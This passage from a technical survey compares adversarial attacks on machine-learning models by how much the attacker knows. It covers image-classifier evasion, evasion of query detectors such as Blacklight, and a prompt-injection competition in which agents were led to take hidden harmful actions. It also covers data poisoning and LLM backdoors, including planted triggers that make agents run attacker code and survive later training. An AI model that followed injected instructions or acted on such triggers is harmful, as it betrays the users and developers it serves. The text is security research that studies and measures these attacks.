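| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures in the HopSkipJump column look too low. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) attacked the same type of classifier and needed a median of 3,591 queries to get within a stricter limit of 8/255. The difference probably comes from how each team ran the attack, so the table may exaggerate the progress since then.

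Robust models are harder to evade. With 1,000 queries, the best label-only attack Liu and colleagues tried succeeded 22.5% of the time on a robust CIFAR-10 model and 50.5% on a robust ImageNet model.

Withholding scores still makes an attack harder. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), a score-based attack did better than a version of HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, that had ten times as many queries. HopSkipJump's images lay right on the decision boundary, and many returned to their correct label when their pixel values were rounded to save them as ordinary 8-bit files. Extra queries made this happen more often because they moved the images closer to the originals.

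### Tests on commercial services

Laboratory tests often give attackers an advantage they would not have against a real service. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, point out that researchers usually add their changes just before the image enters the model. A customer of an online service has to upload a file, which the service may shrink to a size the customer doesn't know. JPEG compression and resizing can both remove part of the attack. Some published attacks relied on pixel values that no image file can contain.

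Wu and colleagues repeated three score-based attacks under realistic conditions, apparently on a cloud service they had built. Square Attack and Bandits did clearly worse there than on a local model. SimBA succeeded only about 5% of the time in either setting, with a limit of 1,000 queries.

Newer attacks have overcome much of this difficulty. Liu and colleagues attacked four commercial image-labelling services, again with a limit of 0.05 per pixel. They succeeded on 100% of images with Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, 90% with Baidu and 75% with Tencent. The median successful attack took 21 to 23 queries. The attack's changes to the images form coarse patterns, which may survive compression better than changes to single pixels.

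Using surrogate models can reduce the number of queries further. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports fooling Google Cloud Vision on 91 of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries, using 20 surrogate models. The test counted any change in the top label as a success, so a switch from one accurate label to another could count. *TransferBench* argues that researchers have tested such few-query methods under overly favourable conditions, and questions whether the queries were necessary.

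### The cost of queries

The price of a query hardly limits these attacks. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports that Clarifai, an image-recognition company, charged $2.40 or more per 1,000 queries, and Wu and colleagues give a typical price of about $1 per 1,000. At the lower price, an attack that takes 22 queries costs about two cents. Time matters more for longer attacks, since 1,000 queries take between 8 and 33 minutes at half a second to two seconds each. A strict query limit is a bigger obstacle, but only some of the practitioners in the 2023 survey had one.

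Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the total number of queries is the wrong measure for systems that look for harmful content. A website hardly notices a user who uploads harmless pictures, but may suspend one whose pictures its filter repeatedly blocks. They call the blocked inputs flagged queries and calculate the cost of an attack as:

Cost = total queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c_flagged

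Here c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. In tests on ImageNet that counted a query as flagged when the model returned the correct label, between 50% and 84% of the queries in existing attacks were flagged. To get within 8/255, RayS needed a median of 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged, and HopSkipJump needed 3,591, of which 1,789 were flagged.

Suppose a query costs a tenth of a cent, the service closes an account after ten flagged queries, and a new account costs $1. Each flagged query then adds ten cents. RayS costs $0.33 in query fees but almost $25 in total, and HopSkipJump costs about $182. A $20 fraud would be profitable if the attacker paid only for queries, but not if they also had to replace accounts.

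An attacker can find the boundary with fewer flagged queries by using a search that takes more queries in total. If there are 1,000 possible positions, repeated halving takes ten queries, of which about five are flagged. Starting from the accepted side and moving one position at a time gets only one query flagged but may take 1,000 in total. Moving in steps of about 32 until a query is flagged, then going back to the last accepted position and moving one at a time, takes at most about 63 queries, with two flagged.

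Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to cut the flagged queries in RayS by a little more than half, though the total number of queries rose two- to threefold. In the example above, that would reduce the cost from $25 to about $13. They also tried it with 200 pictures on a commercial detector of sexual images, where the number of flagged queries needed to reach a median change of 32/255 fell from 172 to 79. Changes of that size are visible, but people could still see what the pictures showed.

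The same approach works poorly for HopSkipJump. It cuts flagged queries by less than half but multiplies unflagged ones by at least 350. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that such attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. At a tenth of a cent each, a million queries cost $1,000, so the attacker in the example would lose money with the stealthier version. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

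Scores can let an attacker avoid flags altogether if the model is simple. In the linear example, the attacker can measure all the weights by changing a harmless input, because the weights don't depend on the input. The attacker can't rely on this with a neural network, because its gradient near a harmless image may be a poor guide to its gradient near a harmful one.

### Detecting the search

A query-based attack sends many nearly identical inputs, which few ordinary users do. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a defence that compares short fingerprints of recent queries and raises an alarm when too many match. The defence detected the Boundary Attack, a forerunner of HopSkipJump, after fewer than 40 queries on average.

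Liu and colleagues tested seven attacks against Blacklight and reported that it detected five older ones every time and a sixth 95% of the time.

Liu and colleagues modified their own attack to evade detection. The modified version was never detected and still fooled the model on 43% of images within 100 queries. An attacker can also spread queries over many accounts, which makes the queries harder to match if the service checks each account separately.

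Other defences change the model's answers. Zheng and colleagues found that adding random noise mostly made attacks need more queries, without greatly reducing their eventual success. Adversarial training had the opposite effect, reducing success rather than raising the number of queries. AAA, which steers score-based attacks in the wrong direction, greatly reduced their success at low query counts. It needs no compute-intensive training, but it does not protect against label-only attacks.

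### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the closest counterpart to black-box evasion for language models. The attacker writes text instead of adjusting pixels, reads the response if there is one, and tries again. The text only has to reach the model, so there is no limit on how far it can differ from an original input.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Participants planted text in emails, files or web pages that an AI agent would read while doing a task for someone else. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and give no sign of it in its final reply to the user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

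That is 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. A success rate therefore means little unless the researchers state what counts as an attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes, or 3.4%, but also gives an overall rate of 12.7%. A similar difference in counting may explain the gap.

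Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers would often have to guess both. The models also date from 2025. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

Attacks transferred between language models, but mostly in one direction. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who practises on a model that is easy to attack may therefore learn little that helps against a more robust one.

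### Success over repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance of success, s, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Even the most resistant model in the competition looks weak by this formula, but the formula overstates the attacker's chances when some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose attempts succeed 1% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest. The average success rate is 0.5%, so the formula gives success on 99% of tasks after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure can't exceed 50%.

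The competition shows the same effect. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 tasks, an average of 324 per task. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success on about 30 of the tasks. Participants succeeded on 13. Part of the difference may be because they did not divide their attempts evenly.

Attempts are also not independent when attackers reuse the same idea. One template, with small changes, worked on 21 of the 41 tasks designed for the competition and on nine models. Someone who sends the same text to 10,000 users of one model might therefore succeed with thousands of them or with almost none. The formula can also underestimate attackers' chances, because they may learn from their failures. It doesn't suit the image attacks, where each query builds on the answers to earlier ones.

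A ban limits the number of attempts. If each failure has a chance b of ending the attack, the chance of eventual success is:

s / (s + (1 − s)b)

When s is 0.5% and b is 5%, the attacker succeeds only 9% of the time, no matter how many attempts they are willing to make. If s rises to 8.5% and b stays the same, the attacker succeeds 65% of the time. Banning attackers quickly is therefore most useful when the model already resists most attempts.

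### Evasion at the three levels compared

The results from commercial services suggest that attackers with less knowledge can sometimes be more successful. A black-box attacker with a few dozen queries can do better than a grey-box attacker who gets one attempt and no answer. As in Lowd and Meek's spam experiments, the missing knowledge mainly means that the attack takes more effort. This supports the "realistic" verdict in the nine-cell table. A company can defend itself by penalising failed attempts as well as by making its model robust.

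The success rates below come from different tests, so small differences between rows mean little. The payoffs are judgements based on the costs above.

| Attacker | Success | Resources | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Nearly 100% on ordinary image classifiers, 20–40% on the best robust ones | The parameters and a little computing | High if the parameters are free; a break-in needs a large or repeatable gain |
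| Grey-box, one surrogate | 6–23% on three commercial multimodal models | One downloaded model, no queries | Low unless failures cost little |
| Grey-box, several surrogates | 56–82% on commercial multimodal models | Several downloaded models, no queries | Good, even with a single attempt |
| Black-box, scores | 81–100% for Square Attack on five local classifiers | Up to 10,000 queries, or about $10 | Good for large gains if the service allows that many queries |
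| Black-box, labels only | 75–100% on four commercial services | About 22 queries, or two cents, plus any replacement accounts | High if failures go unpunished; can be negative if they cost accounts |
| Black-box, prompt injection | 0.5–8.5% per attempt on 2025 models | Time to write attacks and a way to reach the agent | Depends on what the agent can do and how many attempts the attacker gets |

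## Poisoning a known training process

A poisoner has to predict how altered data will affect a model that has not been trained yet, usually with only one attempt, whereas an evasion attacker works on a trained model and can often see whether the attack succeeded. Knowing the training process helps the poisoner predict the effect, but how much it helps depends on the poisoner's goal.

### Three goals

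Poisoning can be untargeted (making the model worse at everything), targeted (changing the answer to one chosen input) or a backdoor. Researchers judge untargeted attacks by the rise in overall error, and the other two by how often they produce the chosen wrong answer.

A company will probably notice a large fall in accuracy and retrain, so an untargeted attack mainly suits someone who wants to do damage. A targeted attack benefits the attacker once, while a backdoor can be used repeatedly if the attacker gets the trigger into the input each time.

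The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that large neural networks can memorise poisoned examples without getting much worse at ordinary ones. This helps targeted and backdoor attacks but probably hinders untargeted ones. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* gives this ability as the reason researchers expect neural networks to resist untargeted attacks.

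### A poisoned average

An average is the simplest model to poison. Suppose a company averages 1,000 values, of which 990 are clean, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker supplies the other ten. If each of the attacker's values is 50, the average rises by 10 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.5.

A filter that discards every value more than 3 away from zero removes all ten. If the clean values follow a bell curve, it also removes about three of them. An attacker who knows the cut-off can use 2.9 instead. All ten values then get through, but they move the average by only 0.029. An average of 1,000 such values typically varies by about 0.032 by chance, so the company would hardly notice. To move the average by 0.5 with values of 2.9, the attacker would have to supply about 17% of the data instead of 1%.

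An attacker who knows the defence can therefore get poisoned data past it, but the defence still removes 94% of the effect. Models with many parameters can give the attacker more scope to do damage. In a regression test with 100 training examples, *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) limited the attacker to changing the recorded answers by 3% of their overall magnitude, and the error on clean data more than doubled.

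The attacker may not need the exact cut-off either. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) assumes the attacker knows the training data, features and model, but not the defence. Poisoned data designed to look normal got past the existing defences, and some defended models did worse than an undefended one.

### The two-level problem

For most models, the attacker can't work out the effect of a poisoned example by simple division. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* writes the untargeted attack as one optimisation problem inside another:

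maximise L(D_val, w*) over x′, where w* minimises 𝓛(D_tr ∪ {(x′, y)}, w) over w

The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training, which finds the parameters w* that best fit the clean training data D_tr plus a poisoned example x′ with label y. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses x′ so that w* gives the highest loss on the clean validation data D_val. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss on the chosen input paired with the wrong label.

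To improve x′ step by step, the attacker needs its gradient, which has two parts:

effect of x′ on the loss = (effect of x′ on w*) × (effect of w* on the loss)

In the averaging example, w* is the average, and raising one of the 1,000 values by 1 raises it by 0.001. In other models, the effect of x′ on w* depends on all the other training examples, because they also affect the parameters. It also depends on what the learning algorithm minimises and on the parameters at which training stops. An attacker has to estimate any of these they don't know.

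Even with full knowledge, the calculation takes a lot of computation. The exact method uses a matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters, so a model with a million parameters needs a trillion entries. The parameters also change whenever the poison does, so the attacker has to keep recalculating them.

For this reason, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* calls efficient untargeted poisoning of neural networks an open problem. Researchers have since found faster approximations but often test them on small models. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) poisons classifiers of handwritten digits and an image network with only two convolutional layers.

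### Gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) describes a method for targeted attacks that needs less computation. The attacker calculates the gradient that would train a model to give the target image the wrong label. The attacker then slightly alters some training images, which keep their correct labels, until their combined gradient points in the same direction. When the victim trains on these images, each step also makes the wrong label for the target more likely.

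For a small training step of size η, the change in the loss for the wrong answer is roughly:

Δℓ ≈ −η × ‖g_target‖ × ‖g_poison‖ × cos θ

Here g_target is the gradient the attacker wants, g_poison is the gradient the altered images produce, and θ is the angle between them. The loss for the wrong answer falls fastest when the two gradients point the same way (cos θ = 1), and the poison has no effect when they are at right angles. Clean images also change the parameters, so the gradients have to stay aligned through much of the training.

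This avoids solving the inner problem again after every change to the poison. The attacker needs a model whose gradients are similar to the victim's, but not the victim's final parameters. *Witches' Brew* reports that its method was the first to cause targeted errors in modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset. The attack altered only a small fraction of the images, and the changes were hard to see.

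### What a common test found

Papers on poisoning often test each attack under conditions that suit it. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) compared six attacks under the same rules. Each attack could change a pixel by at most 8/255 and had randomly chosen targets.

In the first set of tests, the victim used a form of transfer learning, starting from a network trained on other images, keeping its feature extractor fixed and training only a final layer. The white-box attacker had that exact extractor, while the black-box attacker had a different one. In the second set, the victim trained the whole network from scratch. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the training images were poisoned in both sets (25 of 2,500 for transfer learning and 500 of 50,000 for training from scratch). On TinyImageNet, the attacker had 250 poisoned images.

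| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, white-box | TinyImageNet, black-box | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |
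| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

The paper's appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 transfer-learning figures for feature collision, convex polytope and the two backdoors, but the same ones for Bullseye polytope.

The first three attacks make the extractor give poisoned images features similar to the target's, though the images don't look like the target to a person. The final layer then tends to give the target the same label as the poison. Bullseye polytope succeeded 85% to 100% of the time when the attacker used the same extractor as the victim, but about 10% of the time otherwise, because a different extractor gives the images different features.

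The benchmark has no grey-box column, but its from-scratch tests include a setting close to grey-box. A victim who trains from scratch starts from random parameters, so even a well-informed attacker can't know the final parameters in advance, though they may still know the architecture. Witches' Brew succeeded 45% of the time when the victim used the attacker's architecture, and 25% and 8% of the time when the victim used two others.

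For an attack that would bring in $10,000, knowing the extractor is worth about $7,650 to an attacker using Bullseye polytope on CIFAR-10, and knowing the architecture is worth about $2,850 to one using Witches' Brew. When a developer starts from a public extractor, as many do, knowledge of the extractor may be easier to get as well as more valuable.

Using several surrogate models helps a poisoner, as it helps an evasion attacker. With 250 poisoned images out of 2,500, black-box feature collision succeeded 17% of the time with one surrogate architecture and 69% with several. But 10% of the data is a lot for an attacker to control. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for ten categories, no website supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results, and most supplied far fewer.

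Small training details also affect whether poisoning works. In setups close to their original ones, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and the clean-label backdoor 86%. Switching to a standard optimiser where necessary and adding routine steps such as randomly flipping and cropping the training images cut those rates to 51% and 1% respectively. An attacker who knows the data and architecture but not these settings could badly misjudge the chance of success.

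The share of poisoned data also predicts success poorly. With 1% of the images poisoned, the convex polytope attack succeeded every time with 5 poisoned images among 500, but only 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. Between the same two dataset sizes, the clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 92%.

Another practical weakness of targeted attacks is that the attacker prepares them for one exact picture. Flipping that picture left to right cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 7%. Someone who wants a camera to misidentify their car can't be sure it will take the photograph they planned for. A backdoor avoids this problem, but larger triggers worked better and would be easier to spot. Enlarging the hidden-trigger patch from 3 × 3 to 8 × 8 pixels raised the success rate from 20% to 69%.

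### Which knowledge matters most

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, tested what happens when a poisoner lacks one kind of knowledge at a time. Their FAIL model describes an attacker along four dimensions:

- Features: which of the model's features the attacker knows.
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the learning method.
- Instances: which training examples the attacker has.
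- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

Leverage is a capability, and the other three are knowledge.

Suciu and colleagues also designed a targeted attack called StingRay, which leaves labelling to the victim. To get a malicious Android app past a detector, the attacker adds a few of its features to harmless apps. If the victim still labels these apps harmless, the detector learns to treat those features as less suspicious. Getting the harmless label often seems feasible. The researchers modified thousands of apps this way, and when VirusTotal still considered the original app harmless, it also considered the modified version harmless 89% of the time.

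The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on the victim, counting only those that had worked on the attacker's own model. The first row is the white-box case.

| What the attacker lacked | Image classifier | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 50% |
| Some features | 63–71% | 3–12% |
| Details of the algorithm | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Part of the training data | 68% | 27% |
| The exact training data, with similar data as a substitute | 62–69% | 21–29% |
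| Control over some features | 70–78% | 32% |

On images, the attacker's missing knowledge hardly mattered. But StingRay had a strong advantage there, because it poisoned an already trained network through further updates. The attacker could supply between an eighth and all of the images in a batch, which is more control than all but a few outsiders would have, and the researchers used whichever share worked best.

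On malware, hiding features from the attacker weakened the attack most. When the attacker knew only 20% of the features, 79% of attacks succeeded on the surrogate but just 3% succeeded on the real detector. Suppose each attack costs $500 and a success earns $1,000. This attacker would expect to make $290 per attempt but would lose $470 on average. An evasion attacker with query access would soon discover the mistake, but a poisoner may not find out until after paying for the whole attack.

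An attacker with full knowledge of a system can still fail if they can alter only some of its inputs. Suciu and colleagues also attacked a system that uses Twitter posts and vulnerability databases, among other data, to predict which software flaws criminals will exploit. The attacker could post tweets but could not alter the databases, and only 6% of white-box attacks succeeded. Another system predicts data breaches, partly from blacklists of suspicious computers. Attacks on it succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker could influence only a limited number of the blacklist features, and 63% when the attacker could influence more.

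The usual filters did little to stop StingRay. One of them, RONI, removes any example that noticeably lowers accuracy when added to the training data. It caught none of the poison in the malware tests it completed, because each poisoned app did little harm alone. Checking the image classifier this way would have meant training more than 50,000 networks.

### When a surrogate beats the real model

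Knowing more about the target model does not always let an attacker produce more damaging poison. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* tested poisoning on classifiers of handwritten digits, with up to 125 poisoned images added to 500 clean training images. For some pairs of models, poison computed on a surrogate raised the target's error more than poison computed on the target itself.

This can happen because the search for good poison stops at the first peak it reaches. Suppose a poisoned example can take five positions in a row, which give the victim's model error rates of 10%, 14%, 12%, 18% and 25%. A search that starts at the first position and moves only while the error rises will stop at the second, at 14%. On a smoother surrogate model, the errors might be 9%, 11%, 13%, 16% and 20%. The same search would reach the last position, which gives 25% on the victim's model.

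The white-box attacker could also have used the surrogate, so the extra knowledge did not make the best possible attack worse. But a white-box result from this kind of search is only the best attack that one method found. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) notes that earlier work did not certify its attack as the best possible. Reported white-box rates may therefore understate what a fully informed poisoner could do.

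Simple surrogates usually transfer best in evasion attacks, but the best surrogates for poisoning were generally about as complex as the target, because their gradients then aligned better with the target's. A poisoning attacker would therefore benefit from knowing how strongly the victim regularises the model, which most definitions of grey-box knowledge leave out. Random forests resisted the poisoning well, as did neural networks when the surrogate was a simple linear model.

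### The evidence that poisoning fails

Raff and colleagues assign poisoning an attack rate of almost zero at every knowledge level. They argue that careful tests often show it to be ineffective, and cite one study, *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021). In that study, the poisoners are ordinary people trying to protect their privacy, and the victim is a company that collects their photographs from the web to train a face-recognition model.

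Users run their photographs through a tool such as Fawkes or LowKey before posting them. The tool makes small changes, computed on surrogate models, so that a model trained on the changed photographs fails to recognise the person in an unaltered one. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the tools on pictures of 530 celebrities. An ordinary model had an error rate of 55% to 77% for protected users and 8% for others. But the company can download the tools too. When the researchers ran the tools on public photographs and trained a model to recognise both the altered and the original versions, its error rate was no higher for protected users than for anyone else.

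A company that knows nothing about the tools can defeat them by waiting for newer models. Users cannot change a photograph once the company has copied it, so their protection has to work against every later model. The first version of Fawkes failed against all the models tested except its surrogate, the model it was designed to fool. The second version had a 100% success rate against its own surrogate and worked on several other models, but failed against newer ones. LowKey lasted longer but failed against a model based on CLIP. Upgrading from the first version of Fawkes to the second did not restore lost privacy. When half of a user's photographs had the old protection and half the new, even the second version's surrogate had an error rate of only 6%.

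The study is good evidence that poisoning fails when it has to work for years on unknown models. It is much weaker evidence about a criminal who wants one fraudulent payment approved. The criminal may need to fool only the current model, and a better model next year will not recover the money. The criminal also would not publish the tool for the victim to use in training.

Waiting also works unusually well for faces, because a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. The company can therefore ignore new photographs and rely on those from before the tools existed. Raff and colleagues recommend a similar return to older data, but a fraud or malware detector can't rely on old data for long, because criminals change their methods. Raff and colleagues' other main proposal, signing the data, does not detect poison already present when the company signed it. They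 accept this, but argue that such an attack is harder.

The 100% result against Fawkes's own surrogate also shows how well the attack can work when the poisoner knows the feature extractor, as in the benchmark's Bullseye polytope attack. The study therefore gives little reason to consider white-box poisoning ineffective, although the attacker would still need a way to get poisoned samples into the training data.

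Radiya-Dixit and colleagues combined an accurate model with a robust one, which took over when the first was unsure. The combination resisted the poison and was at least as accurate on ordinary photographs as the accurate model alone. This result also contradicts the "large" accuracy loss that the nine-cell table assigns to robust models under poisoning. Resisting a fixed set of altered pictures is easier than resisting an evasion attacker, who can adapt to the finished model.

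## Poisoning public data without knowing the model

The targeted attacks in the preceding section relied on optimised images and mostly failed when the attacker computed them on the wrong model. A backdoor can be much simpler, because the attacker only has to plant examples in which a trigger always comes with a chosen behaviour. Almost any model that learns from examples can pick up the association. If the trigger is a phrase that appears nowhere else in the training data, no clean examples contradict the planted ones.

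The two image backdoors in Schwarzschild and colleagues' main comparison succeeded at most 10% of the time, but the poisoned images had to keep their correct labels. Someone who writes a whole web page controls both the trigger and the text that follows it. For that attacker, knowing the model matters less than getting the page into the data a developer will collect.

### Weaknesses in data collection

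Most early papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do this in practice, and found two weaknesses in how developers collected data from the web.

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions. Each developer downloads the pictures later, and by then someone else may have bought an expired address. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by buying expired addresses for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues bought a few and served no pictures from them. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

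The other weakness affects snapshots, which are fixed copies of a site that keeps changing. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before then preserves it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, because the snapshot schedule was predictable, an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2%. These figures ignore bans and limits on editing, so a real attacker would probably poison a much smaller share.

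Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M without changing any captions. A model trained on this copy mislabelled a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time. The attacker needed to know the dataset's list of image addresses, so this would count as grey-box under strict definitions, but the list was public and the attacker needed no access to the model.

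Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the method and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six datasets added cryptographic hashes, short codes that no longer match if a file changes. They also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. They told Wikipedia about the snapshot problem and suggested holding each snapshot for a day so that editors could correct it. They estimated that this would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth.

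Hash checks also reject pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 2.9 million pictures from one older dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a strict check would discard 62% of them. General collections of web pages, such as the public archive Common Crawl, have no trusted original to compare with, and Carlini and colleagues left that problem unsolved.

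### A constant number of documents

Earlier experiments on language models let the attacker control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size had runs with about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and twice as many. The training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set and ran every combination three times.

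Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured the output's perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

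Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares a constant number of poisoned documents with the older assumption of a constant share of the training data.

| Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 0.0070% | 3,600 |
| 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

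The share of training data that an attacker must poison falls by a factor of 260 / 6 ≈ 43 from the smallest training set to the largest. If the share had to stay at 0.0070%, the attacker would need about 10,800 documents for the largest set. Larger training sets also draw on more of the web, which gives an attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a partly trained model switch from English to German. They also tested fine-tuning, the later, much smaller stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They used it to teach the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

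With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, the German backdoor succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Knowing the training settings would help an attacker a little. The number of poisoned examples needed on the smallest dataset varied from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. An attacker who doesn't know the rate can plant 90. Getting access to the data is harder, since fine-tuning data usually comes from the company or its contractors.

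### More useful behaviours need more poison

*The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) repeats the finding as a warning to businesses that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to produce gibberish, in models much smaller than the leading ones. Their result does not show that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

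Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor meant to trigger a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent downloads and runs an attacker's program. They trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The attacker could add text to the first stage of training but knew nothing about the model, the other data or the later stages.

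With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model produced the malicious command for 92.7% of test prompts. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could already be present on that company's computers without the attacker putting it there. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%, and the attacker would also have to plant the string somewhere the agent would read it.

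These rates count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 tries produced the command. If every prompt were equally easy, a success rate of about 8% per try would produce the 92.7% figure. A per-try rate of 8% is still serious for an agent that encounters the trigger every day.

When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the rare-string attack worked on 1.4% of prompts, down from 20% at the full dose in the same setup. They ran the smaller dose only once, so the figure is uncertain, but it suggests 250 documents would be far too few for this behaviour. Success also rose with model size, from 13.1% to 92.7% with the file-path trigger, although all three models received the same amount of poison. If that trend continues, the leading models would be easier to poison, but nobody has tested this at their scale.

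Damaging a model in general is different again, because the poison has to compete with clean data on the same subjects. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with randomly corrupted text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It roughly followed:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If the amount of poison stays fixed while the developer uses 43 times as much clean data, the damage falls to about 1/43 of what it was when a is 1, and to about 1/7 when a is 0.5. As training sets grow, a saboteur therefore needs more poison to do the same damage, but someone planting a simple backdoor does not.

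### Whether backdoors survive later training

Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack, because a developer would train the model further before releasing it. In their tests, more clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor. Training on examples of German questions answered in English almost removed it from one model, and 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened it in GPT-3.5-Turbo. But a real developer would not usually know which behaviour to train against.

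In the agent experiment, by contrast, later training did not remove the backdoor. The file-path trigger had a success rate of 92.0% after fine-tuning on example answers, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that this training taught the model how to use tools without correcting what it had learned about the trigger.

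Other results from 2026 fall between these extremes, though the attackers had more access:

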